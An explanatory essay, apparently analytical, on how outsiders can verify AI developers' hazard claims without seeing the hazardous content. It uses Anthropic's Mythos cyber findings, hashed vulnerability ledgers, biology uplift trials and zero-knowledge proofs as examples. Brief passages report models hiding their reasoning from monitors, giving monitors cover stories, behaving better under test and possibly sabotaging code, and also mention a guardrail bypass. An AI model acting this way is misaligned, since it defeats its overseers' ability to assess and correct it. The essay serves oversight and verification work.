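# Verifying a developer's claims about model hazards without access to the hazardous content

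## What a hazard claim asserts and why the proof is withheld

Developers of advanced AI models sometimes make hazard claims, which are statements that a model can cause serious harm or help someone cause it. The material that would prove such a claim is often harmful itself, such as a working program for breaking into other people's computers or a laboratory protocol for making a virus. Developers understandably withhold this hazardous content, so the verifier (a regulator, a court or an expert acting for one) must decide whether to believe the claim without seeing the most direct evidence for it.

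The best-known case dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. Instead, it gave access to roughly fifty organisations that maintain important software, for security work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its test report on the model, attributed the decision largely to the model's skill with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie from later that month, paraphrased this more bluntly as "too dangerous to release". Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The decision was therefore a judgement call that outsiders cannot check against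 the policy's thresholds.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with the model were still unfixed. Anthropic withheld the proof because publicly describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The paper concedes that this makes some of its claims "difficult to verify", and it includes digital fingerprints of some of the withheld files so that readers can check them later. A software flaw loses most of its danger once everyone has installed the fix, but a protocol for making a virus stays dangerous indefinitely.

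Claims of this sort have since become vaguer and larger. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their newest internal models. The public has no test report or fingerprint to check, only the worries of unnamed people.

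### Claim, content and model

The claim, the hazardous content and the model are separate things, and a verifier may need one without the others. A maintainer who receives a bug report can confirm the bug from that content alone, without access to Mythos Preview. Someone who wants to know how often the model succeeds needs the model, but can test it on flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Someone judging how much damage a flaw in a program would do first needs to find out how many hospitals and banks run the program, which requires neither the exploit (the code that turns a flaw into an attack) nor the model.

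A hazard claim can be true of a model but false of the version customers use, because that version includes safeguards. On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, which in Fable 5 pass risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had written in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and in June it judged that it had them. The release is consistent with the original hazard claim, which concerned the model without these filters. If the filters fail, the claim can be true of the product as well. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety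 Superpower*, someone apparently got round Fable's guardrails shortly after the release.

### The four parts of a hazard claim

A hazard claim sounds like one assertion. It is really four:

1. Existence: the model did the dangerous thing at least once.
2. Reliability: it does so often enough to matter.
3. Uplift: a person can do more with the model than with the other tools already available.
4. Consequence: serious harm would follow.

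The cyber claim is that Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and since the maintainers have fixed it, anyone can now inspect it and confirm that it was real. It is harder to verify how much searching the model needed, because the flaw itself doesn't show that. Carlini and colleagues reported that the run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000, and they noted that the smaller figure only makes sense in hindsight.

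The striking figure on reliability comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave two models a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, all fixed in the next version, and asked for working exploits. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test set-up lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, so the figure is not a success rate against Firefox as people use it.

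Schneier and Lie raised a different complaint, that nobody outside knew how many false alarms the model produced. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, partly answers them. By then, reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They found 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. That is a respectable record for finding flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks, because many real flaws never lead to one. For example, Mythos Preview found a serious bug in software that keeps cloud customers apart but could not produce a working exploit for it.

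Even if reliability were beyond doubt, uplift would still be an open question, because it depends on what else an attacker could use. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said that models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this work, and that its engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one in the morning. That is evidence of uplift over having no model at all. Schneier and Lie objected that the security company Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. In June, Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, though he gave no figures. Replication seems to me the better of the two objections, but anyone who repeats a published find already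 knows that there is something to find.

Consequence is the part of a hazard claim that depends least on the model. By 22 May maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. If an attacker with a similar model had struck that week, the damage would have depended on the 455 unfixed flaws, how many machines ran the affected software and how quickly defenders noticed. No test of Mythos Preview can measure these factors.

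In the biological case, the claim is that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way, and its evidence included a trial that directly measured how much the model helped. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had sixteen hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Other scientists have already published a recovery of this virus. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible eighteen, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

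So people with doctorates got some uplift, on paper. This did not prove existence in the strong sense, meaning a protocol that works, because nobody produced a complete one and the average result fell well short of the 1.8-failure threshold that Anthropic would have counted as notable. The test of reliability involved a dozen people. On consequence, Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol is a long way from success in the laboratory. A cyber verifier can close the equivalent gap by running the exploit against a spare machine, but in biology it would be unethical to run the final experiment.

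### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers have several conflicting interests in how people fill gaps like these. If they had none, a verifier could tolerate the gaps.

The obvious reason to exaggerate is publicity. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Sam Altman, who is not neutral because he runs the rival company OpenAI, compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but argued that fear also helps to justify keeping control of AI with a trusted few. Danger is a respectable reason to restrict access, but the restrictions can also benefit the developer's business. Fable's filters, for instance, divert certain requests about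 distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers) along with those about hacking and biology.

A company that has persuaded lawmakers that a catastrophe is possible may also influence the threshold at which a law applies. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* calls it ironic that Anthropic, having warned of existential risk, proposed a safety bill that applies only from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whatever the motive, that threshold excludes a great deal of ordinary harm.

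I don't think the marketing charge is convincing on its own, however, because holding a product back costs money. Willison, an independent developer, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Schneier and Lie themselves took the decision to delay as evidence of seriousness.

Developers also have reasons to understate hazards, and these are probably stronger. Testing takes time, delay loses sales, and an admission of danger may turn up later in a lawsuit. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quoted the filing's warning that a serious accident with any company's model could bring sweeping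 regulation to the whole industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", whereas critics in June had accused it of hype. The employees who spoke to Mills were worried about understatement, fearing that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

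A developer can also make an honest mistake. Anthropic said in its S-1 filing that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A verifier must be able to catch both overstated and understated hazards. Punishing only exaggeration teaches developers to keep quiet, while punishing only silence encourages them to raise too many alarms. The two kinds of error also call for different methods. To test an alarming claim, the verifier can ask the developer for a demonstration. A reassuring claim can't be demonstrated in the same way, so someone has to search thoroughly for the hazard. The result of that search depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. On one programming task in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 made a piece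 of code run 190 times faster with the standard supporting software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. A tester who stopped at the first figure would have underestimated the speedup the model could achieve by more than half.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

With so many motives about, an announcement by itself should move a verifier rather little. The usual way to say how much any piece of evidence should move someone is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for using it is short:

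odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a verifier is 30% confident in a hazard claim. The odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four gives about 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred claims, of which thirty are true. Suppose the result appears for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. That makes 24 true claims and 14 false ones, so 63% of the claims with that result (24 of 38) are true. If the result instead appears for 80% of both kinds, that makes 24 true claims and 56 false ones, so 30% (24 of 80) are true. This is the same share the verifier started with, so the second result is no evidence for a claim, however impressive it looks.

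A test can also lower confidence in a claim. If the first test does not give the result that would support the claim, 6 true claims and 56 false ones remain, and confidence drops to about 10%. A test that could not have come out badly for the developer therefore provides little evidence.

The ratio applies to one part of a claim at a time. A spectacular exploit is strong evidence that a capability exists but weak evidence that it is reliable, because a developer who runs a model often enough will get a few spectacular exploits whether it succeeds one time in ten or one time in a thousand. This is why Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only a highlight reel. A verifier also cannot simply multiply the ratios of several results that share a flaw, since two charts from the same weakened test set-up are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

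### Levels of access

The highest ratio a test can reach depends a good deal on how much access the verifier has to the model. A verifier with the least access sees only documents, such as the developer's reports, test records and correspondence. These can contain a lot of information, but the people who wrote them chose what to include.

The next option is ordinary use, in which the verifier questions the model as a customer would. This tests the product, including its filters, so it can badly mislead anyone who wants to know about the underlying model. For example, if the filters worked, a verifier who put dangerous questions to Fable 5 would be grading answers from Opus 4.8.

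A safeguards-off version removes that obstacle. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only", and the biologists in the virus trial used one. The version they used came from an earlier stage of training than the final model, and Anthropic used automated tests to argue that the two had comparable abilities. A verifier would want to check such a substitution, because a result about one version is only indirect evidence about another.

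The closest level is access to the weights, the numbers that training produces, and to the internals, the activity inside the model as it runs. This is more than a verifier needs for most questions about exploits or protocols, but it matters when the worry is that a model behaves differently under test. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a verifier can't settle the question from the model's answers alone, however many there are. Developers also have the most reason to refuse this level of access, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

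## What developers publish: reports, redactions and sealed findings

A verifier with no access to a model has to start from what the developer publishes. Most large developers release a model report, often called a "system card", with each important model. Some also publish a risk report, which is an argument about how likely a particular catastrophe is. Developers leave things out of both, but when a finding is too dangerous to print, they can still publish a digital fingerprint of it, as Anthropic did in April. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic had refused to release the details of its Glasswing findings and just said "trust us". Outsiders can do somewhat better than trusting the developer, but they have to pay close attention to who chose which results to publish.

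### What model reports leave out

A typical report on a dangerous capability describes the threat, lists the tests, gives the model's scores and concludes whether the model has crossed some threshold. In biology, many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. To interpret a benchmark score of 59%, the reader needs to know how hard the questions are, how well human experts do, how much effort the testers put into elicitation, and what score would have worried the developer.

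*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and seven colleagues, turns these needs into a checklist of 28 criteria. They cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point for a criterion if it includes the key information, and half a point if it includes much of that information but omits something important.

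*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against this standard. It marked each benchmark separately, because a developer may document one test well and another badly. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented benchmark in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

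Even the best-documented tests left out close to half of what an outside reviewer would want. Some of these gaps are easy to fix, because the companies omitted different things. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, even partly. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have falsified its conclusion.

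The missing falsification conditions are the most serious gap for a verifier. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a test could have come out badly for the developer. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not say how it would combine the results into a higher or lower verdict.

Reed and colleagues also worked through examples in which a small omission changed the meaning of a score. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked for every correct answer, which is much harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably no longer distinguished the two models, and anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement.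 This was hardly concealment, because SecureBio published its recommended format only after the report came out.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The results look considerably more alarming when compared with published scores for human experts, as Reed and colleagues did. They found that the model beat the experts on three benchmarks and may have matched them on the other three, though the comparison on the virology test is loose because the experts had answered a harder version.

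To test Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published no sample, so readers could not tell whether the answers were facts or plans. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one example with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in earlier work. For elicitation methods that might help an attacker, they suggest giving the full details to an independent party who can publicly vouch for them. Under STREAM, a detail withheld for security reasons counts as reported if a third party attests to it.

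The study is limited to three reports, now about eighteen months old, from companies that were already among the most open. All three graders had helped write the standard. They left out red-teaming and trials that measure uplift in people, and they had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed over time. A more basic limit is that STREAM measures only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks despite running a bad test or misreporting the result.

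### An outsider who reads the full text

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried the arrangement that Reed and colleagues recommend, in which an outsider reads material withheld from the public. Early in 2026 it examined Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic claims that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own, for example by planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

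According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw the complete report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. They also saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

METR examined how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety passage also concerned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the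 five would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

It is useful for an outsider to attest to this, because ordinary readers have no other way to rule out that the decisive weakness is in the redacted text. (A later section covers some laws that now set rules for redaction.) But a review of redactions covers only text that the developer wrote and then hid. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other things it disclosed privately. In one important disclosure, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The public report contained no redaction that would have alerted readers to this. The disclosure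 made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

METR also checked the reasoning, and some of its best objections didn't depend on confidential material. Anthropic's risk report stated that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. The public system card added that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and considered a small staff survey an unreliable way to detect a new capability in any case.

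Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the company's tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A verifier has no such record when the developer has not released the model to the public.

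Readers also have to take parts of this review on trust. In several places METR softened or dropped an objection because of private information that it did not share. Anthropic could redact sensitive material from the review and had a general right to veto publication. METR reworded one minor point at this stage and disclosed the change. A veto is worrying because the public might see only the favourable reviews. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR say publicly, throughout, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

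The record of revisions is a second safeguard. Anthropic changed its report after reading METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and recommended the first, which shows what Anthropic had written before anyone outside objected. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and again published both an original and an updated review (METR, 2026).

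### How a hash commitment works

Sometimes a developer won't let even a trusted reviewer see the evidence yet, as with an exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed. A hash commitment lets the developer seal the evidence now and open it later. It works like this:

1. The developer fixes the document, down to the last character.
2. It puts the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters.
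3. It publishes that string, the hash, and keeps the document secret.
4. Once the danger has passed, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same formula and check that the result matches the published hash. If the developer has changed so much as a comma, it won't.

This works because the hash is hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the document from it, and binding, meaning that the developer can't swap in a different document with the same hash. For a good hash function with an output of *n* bits, reversing a hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Finding two documents that share a hash takes only about 2^(n/2), because any matching pair will do.

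The hashes that Carlini and colleagues published in April have 224 bits, so a dishonest developer would need around 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts to find a match. A machine that tried a billion billion documents every second would take roughly 165 million years. Carlini and colleagues base both properties on the difficulty of reversing a hash. Binding actually depends on the difficulty of finding two documents with the same hash, since a dishonest developer can write both, but SHA-3, the family of functions they used, makes both tasks difficult.

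Hiding breaks down if the document is easy to guess. Suppose a developer seals only the sentence "There is a critical flaw in X", where X is one of a thousand popular programs. An attacker can write out all thousand sentences, hash each one and look for the match, which takes a laptop well under a second. The remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it:

commitment = hash(document + random number)

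With a 256-bit random number added, the attacker has to guess that number too, which multiplies the thousand possibilities by 2²⁵⁶. The developer reveals the number along with the document, so checking the document is no harder than before.

A hash proves that a particular text existed by the time the hash became public, but not that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that their sealed files "could be empty". The hash also doesn't show who or what found the flaw, so a skilled employee could have written a report that the developer credits to the model.

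A developer could seal a hundred bug reports, most of them wrong, and open only the ones that turned out to be right. Sealed findings are therefore much better evidence when the developer commits to opening all of them, or at least lets outsiders count the ones it never opened. In April, Anthropic sealed fifteen documents and promised to open each within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

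### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

In May, Anthropic began doing this on a much larger scale. Its public dashboard includes a ledger in which every entry is a hash of one finding's details. The original version listed findings that Anthropic had already reported to the software's maintainers, as Anthropic explained at the time, while the current one also includes findings that it plans to report. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. The same page, by Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for the whole programme:

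| Stage | Findings | Who has checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude, at minimum |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | The firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2%) | The firms |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | The firms |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | No outside firm |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Anthropic describes all 5,087 reported findings as "disclosed", by which it means that it told the maintainers, not the public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. About 63% of the reports went out without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that these unchecked reports may include false positives. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, which means only that somebody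 replied.

"Confirmed" also covers more than it seems to. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, the faulty code can't normally be reached. It recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. Maintainers have little reason to spend time patching a bug that isn't real.

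The 94.2% rate is reliable for the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, but it may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the firms critical and high-severity findings first rather than a typical selection. The reviews so far are compatible with about 29,800 more real flaws if the same rate holds, about 15,800 if half of the unreviewed candidates are real, and about 6,300 if a fifth are.

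The rate for the rest is probably lower, because the candidates include every crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before anyone sorted them. Ottenheimer, a security blogger, made the same objection to Anthropic's figures from May, when there were 23,019 candidates. The rate for the rest could in principle be higher instead, since a bug isn't more likely to be real just because it's severe.

Anthropic was more careful in May than this criticism might suggest. It projected nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws by applying its results only to the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, of which reviewers had checked more than a quarter. The projection still assumes that the checked candidates were typical of the rest. A random sample would settle this with little extra work. If the firms reviewed 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, they would know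 the true rate to within about five percentage points, and they have already reviewed sixteen times that many.

### Withdrawn, duplicate and backdated entries

A public list of hashed findings is less informative if the developer can remove the ones that prove wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company never removes a hash. If it retracts a finding, the hash and date stay on the list, labeled "withdrawn". If two findings turn out to be the same bug, it labels one "duplicate".

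Until Anthropic reveals a finding, a withdrawn entry shows only its hash and date, so an outsider can't tell why it was withdrawn. The finding may have been wrong, which counts against the model, or somebody else may already have reported the bug. Anthropic may also have only edited the text, which produces a new hash and so a new entry.

The main outside check of the ledger, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), counted 2,736 entries after an update in late August. Of these, maintainers had fixed 202, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, said this made him question the 91.4% true-positive rate Anthropic then claimed. The counts raise some doubt about the rate but don't show that it was wrong, because an unknown share of the 245 withdrawals were edits rather than retractions.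 Anthropic could clear this up by publishing a reason for every withdrawal, and a word like "edited" or "retracted" would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

The other discrepancies Garrity found are harder to explain. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, and the separate lists of public advisories didn't match the ledger either. For 18 of the findings that Anthropic had revealed, a patch had appeared before Anthropic reported the flaw. Some of these may have been real flaws that others found first. For example, VulnCheck noted in June that another company had found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library well before Anthropic reported it.

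There were many more duplicates than the two that Garrity saw. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower in November than in October. Anthropic explained that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that lowered its own numbers. But no outsider could have discovered from the hashes that the October totals were too high, because two differently worded reports of the same bug have unrelated hashes.

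The dates need the most caution. Each entry's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says this date can be earlier than when it computed the hash or first listed it. Entries can therefore be backdated, even if innocently. A verifier who wants to know when a finding existed should instead use the earliest date on which someone outside Anthropic saw the hash.

Independent copies help with this. Coopersmith's message records that the ledger had 1,611 entries on 23 May, but it doesn't preserve the hashes. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the whole dataset with each dated version of the page, so anyone who saved that hash can later detect changes to the version. A regulator could do better by having Anthropic send it every new hash on the day the hash is computed.

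Each of the ledger's sealed documents also includes Claude's severity rating. If a security firm later revises its own rating, the published page shows the new value beside the sealed one. Neither Anthropic nor the firm can change an early misjudgement undetected once the hash is public.

The sealed documents seem reasonably safe from guessing. Anthropic's list of their contents includes a technical description, steps for reproducing the bug and a hash of the demonstration file, and a stranger is unlikely to guess all of that exactly. Entries that Anthropic seals early, with many fields still empty, are easier to guess. The list doesn't mention an added random number, which would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

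### The 198 reviews

In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. In the best-known complaint about the company's numbers, published before the ledger, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on just 198 manual reviews.

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases and came within one level in 98%. They reasoned that if this held for the remaining cases, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, though they said they could not be certain.

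The sample of 198 was large enough but not random, because Anthropic had sent the most severe findings to reviewers first. A random sample of that size would put the true rate of agreement between about 85% and 93%, which is precise enough for a claim about "thousands".

The much larger review that Anthropic reported on 22 May confirmed only 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings. This is well below the April figure, even though the May standard was easier to meet. A finding that Claude rated critical and a reviewer rated high counted as confirmed in May, but would not have counted as exact agreement in April. The April projection was too optimistic by roughly a third.

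The November dashboard appears to contradict this, reporting 88.0% exact agreement between Claude and the outside firms across 1,868 findings, almost the same as in April. The difference from May is probably due to selection again. The comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it gives priority to those of high and critical severity. Most false alarms never reach the ledger, and findings that a firm has downgraded are more likely to be waiting in the queue. The May figure includes the rejected findings, so it is the better guide to how far to trust Claude's first opinion.

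Even on this favourable selection, the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of the 302 critical ratings that Claude gave among the 1,868 findings. They rated most of the others high. Maintainers seem to give even lower ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply rules specific to their own projects, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. That is a fair explanation, but it implies that Claude's ratings are a poor measure of how much harm a flaw could do in practice.

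In the November comparison, the firms rated a total of 189 findings critical and 1,222 high. Outside reviewers have therefore confirmed at least 1,411 severe flaws in open-source software, and probably more, since the ledger leaves out many confirmed bugs that Anthropic has not yet reported. That makes "thousands" of severe flaws plausible but not yet demonstrated, and "over a thousand" critical ones look doubtful. The totals also include findings by other Claude models, so they overstate Mythos Preview's results by an unknown amount. Anthropic's partners in Glasswing say they have found more than ten thousand severe flaws in their own products. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own software, but outsiders cannot check that number.

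Public records are consistent with this. In April, VulnCheck could find only one entry in the main international list of known vulnerabilities that explicitly credited Glasswing. By November, Anthropic counted 230 entries in that list for findings in its ledger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the number of high- and critical-severity entries from all sources in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic can't take credit for all of that increase, because OpenAI had started a similar effort. Tom's Hardware was right that 198 reviews could not support the claim in April, but the firms have since confirmed 6,009 of the bugs, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were mostly imaginary.

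## Zero-knowledge proofs that a dangerous thing exists

A hash commitment can show that a secret file existed by a certain date, but the file may be empty or wrong. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about the secret is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it has a working exploit without handing the exploit to anyone.

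A simple game shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Suppose Anna has a red pen and a green pen that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ at all. Ben puts the pens behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but has to guess if they don't. Someone guessing would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million games, so after twenty correct answers Ben should believe her, even though he still doesn't know which pen is red.

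The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover almost always fails.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers test the third property precisely by asking whether the verifier could have written the record of the exchange alone. Ben could, because he knows when he swapped the pens and can fill in Anna's correct answers himself. Since he could have made up the record, he can't have learned from it which pen is red.

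In the formal version given in *zk-Agreements* (2025), the prover shows that she knows a secret *w* for which C(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *x* is public and C is a public test. For a software exploit, *x* would be the program, *w* the input that breaks it, and C a procedure that runs the program on *w* and checks whether it breaks. Someone therefore has to write a mechanical test before anyone can construct such a proof.

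Passing a round of Ben's game has a likelihood ratio of two, because a true claim always passes and a false one passes half the time. Passing twenty rounds multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about a million, more than almost any other evidence about a hazard claim could.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of this idea for nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, but the host country wants to keep the design secret. An ordinary radiograph, an image made by passing radiation through the object, would satisfy the inspector but expose the design.

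*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes the solution. The host preloads a set of detectors, out of the inspector's sight, with the complement of a reference warhead's radiograph, so the counts start higher where less radiation will get through the warhead. The inspector then watches as radiation passes through the object being inspected onto the detectors. If the object matches the reference, the two images add up to the same total everywhere, leaving a flat picture with some random noise and no information about the design. If the object is different, the mismatch shows in the picture. *ZKPs* (2020) compares this to laying a photograph over its own negative.

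The host could try to cheat by preloading a detector so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host must supply several sets of detectors, and the inspector picks at random which to use on the reference and which on the object under inspection. With two sets, a host who has doctored one escapes detection half the time. Ten independent rounds would cut that to one time in 1,024. The detectors have no electronics, so neither side can secretly tamper with them or read them electronically.

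A match shows only that two objects are alike. If the reference is a dud, matching duds will also pass, so the inspector needs a separate reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it from a deployed missile.

### Google's hidden circuits

The most important test of the idea so far concerns quantum code-breaking rather than an AI model. At the end of March 2026, Google's quantum computing team and several outside colleagues announced a way to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum with fewer computing resources, but withheld the method. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) noted in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that earlier work on such proofs appeared to have used only already known flaws.

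No existing quantum computer can carry out the attack, so the dispute is about how large a machine it would take. The two main measures are the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are operations that largely determine the running time. Babbush and colleagues claimed that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could do it. If the machine completed the first half of the calculation in advance, it could break a key about nine minutes after receiving it.

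The team had previously published its circuits (the sequences of quantum operations) in full. This time, Babbush and colleagues argued that publishing the details could help an attacker, and that replacing the cryptography would take far longer than fixing ordinary software. They still wanted to publish the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate them may put off the replacement. But they had to support the estimate with evidence, since an unsupported warning can itself damage a currency that depends on public confidence. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that Google had consulted the US government. They urged other teams to do the same.

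The proof covers the most expensive step of the attack, called point addition, which the full attack performs 28 times. To produce it, Google wrote a checking program that takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

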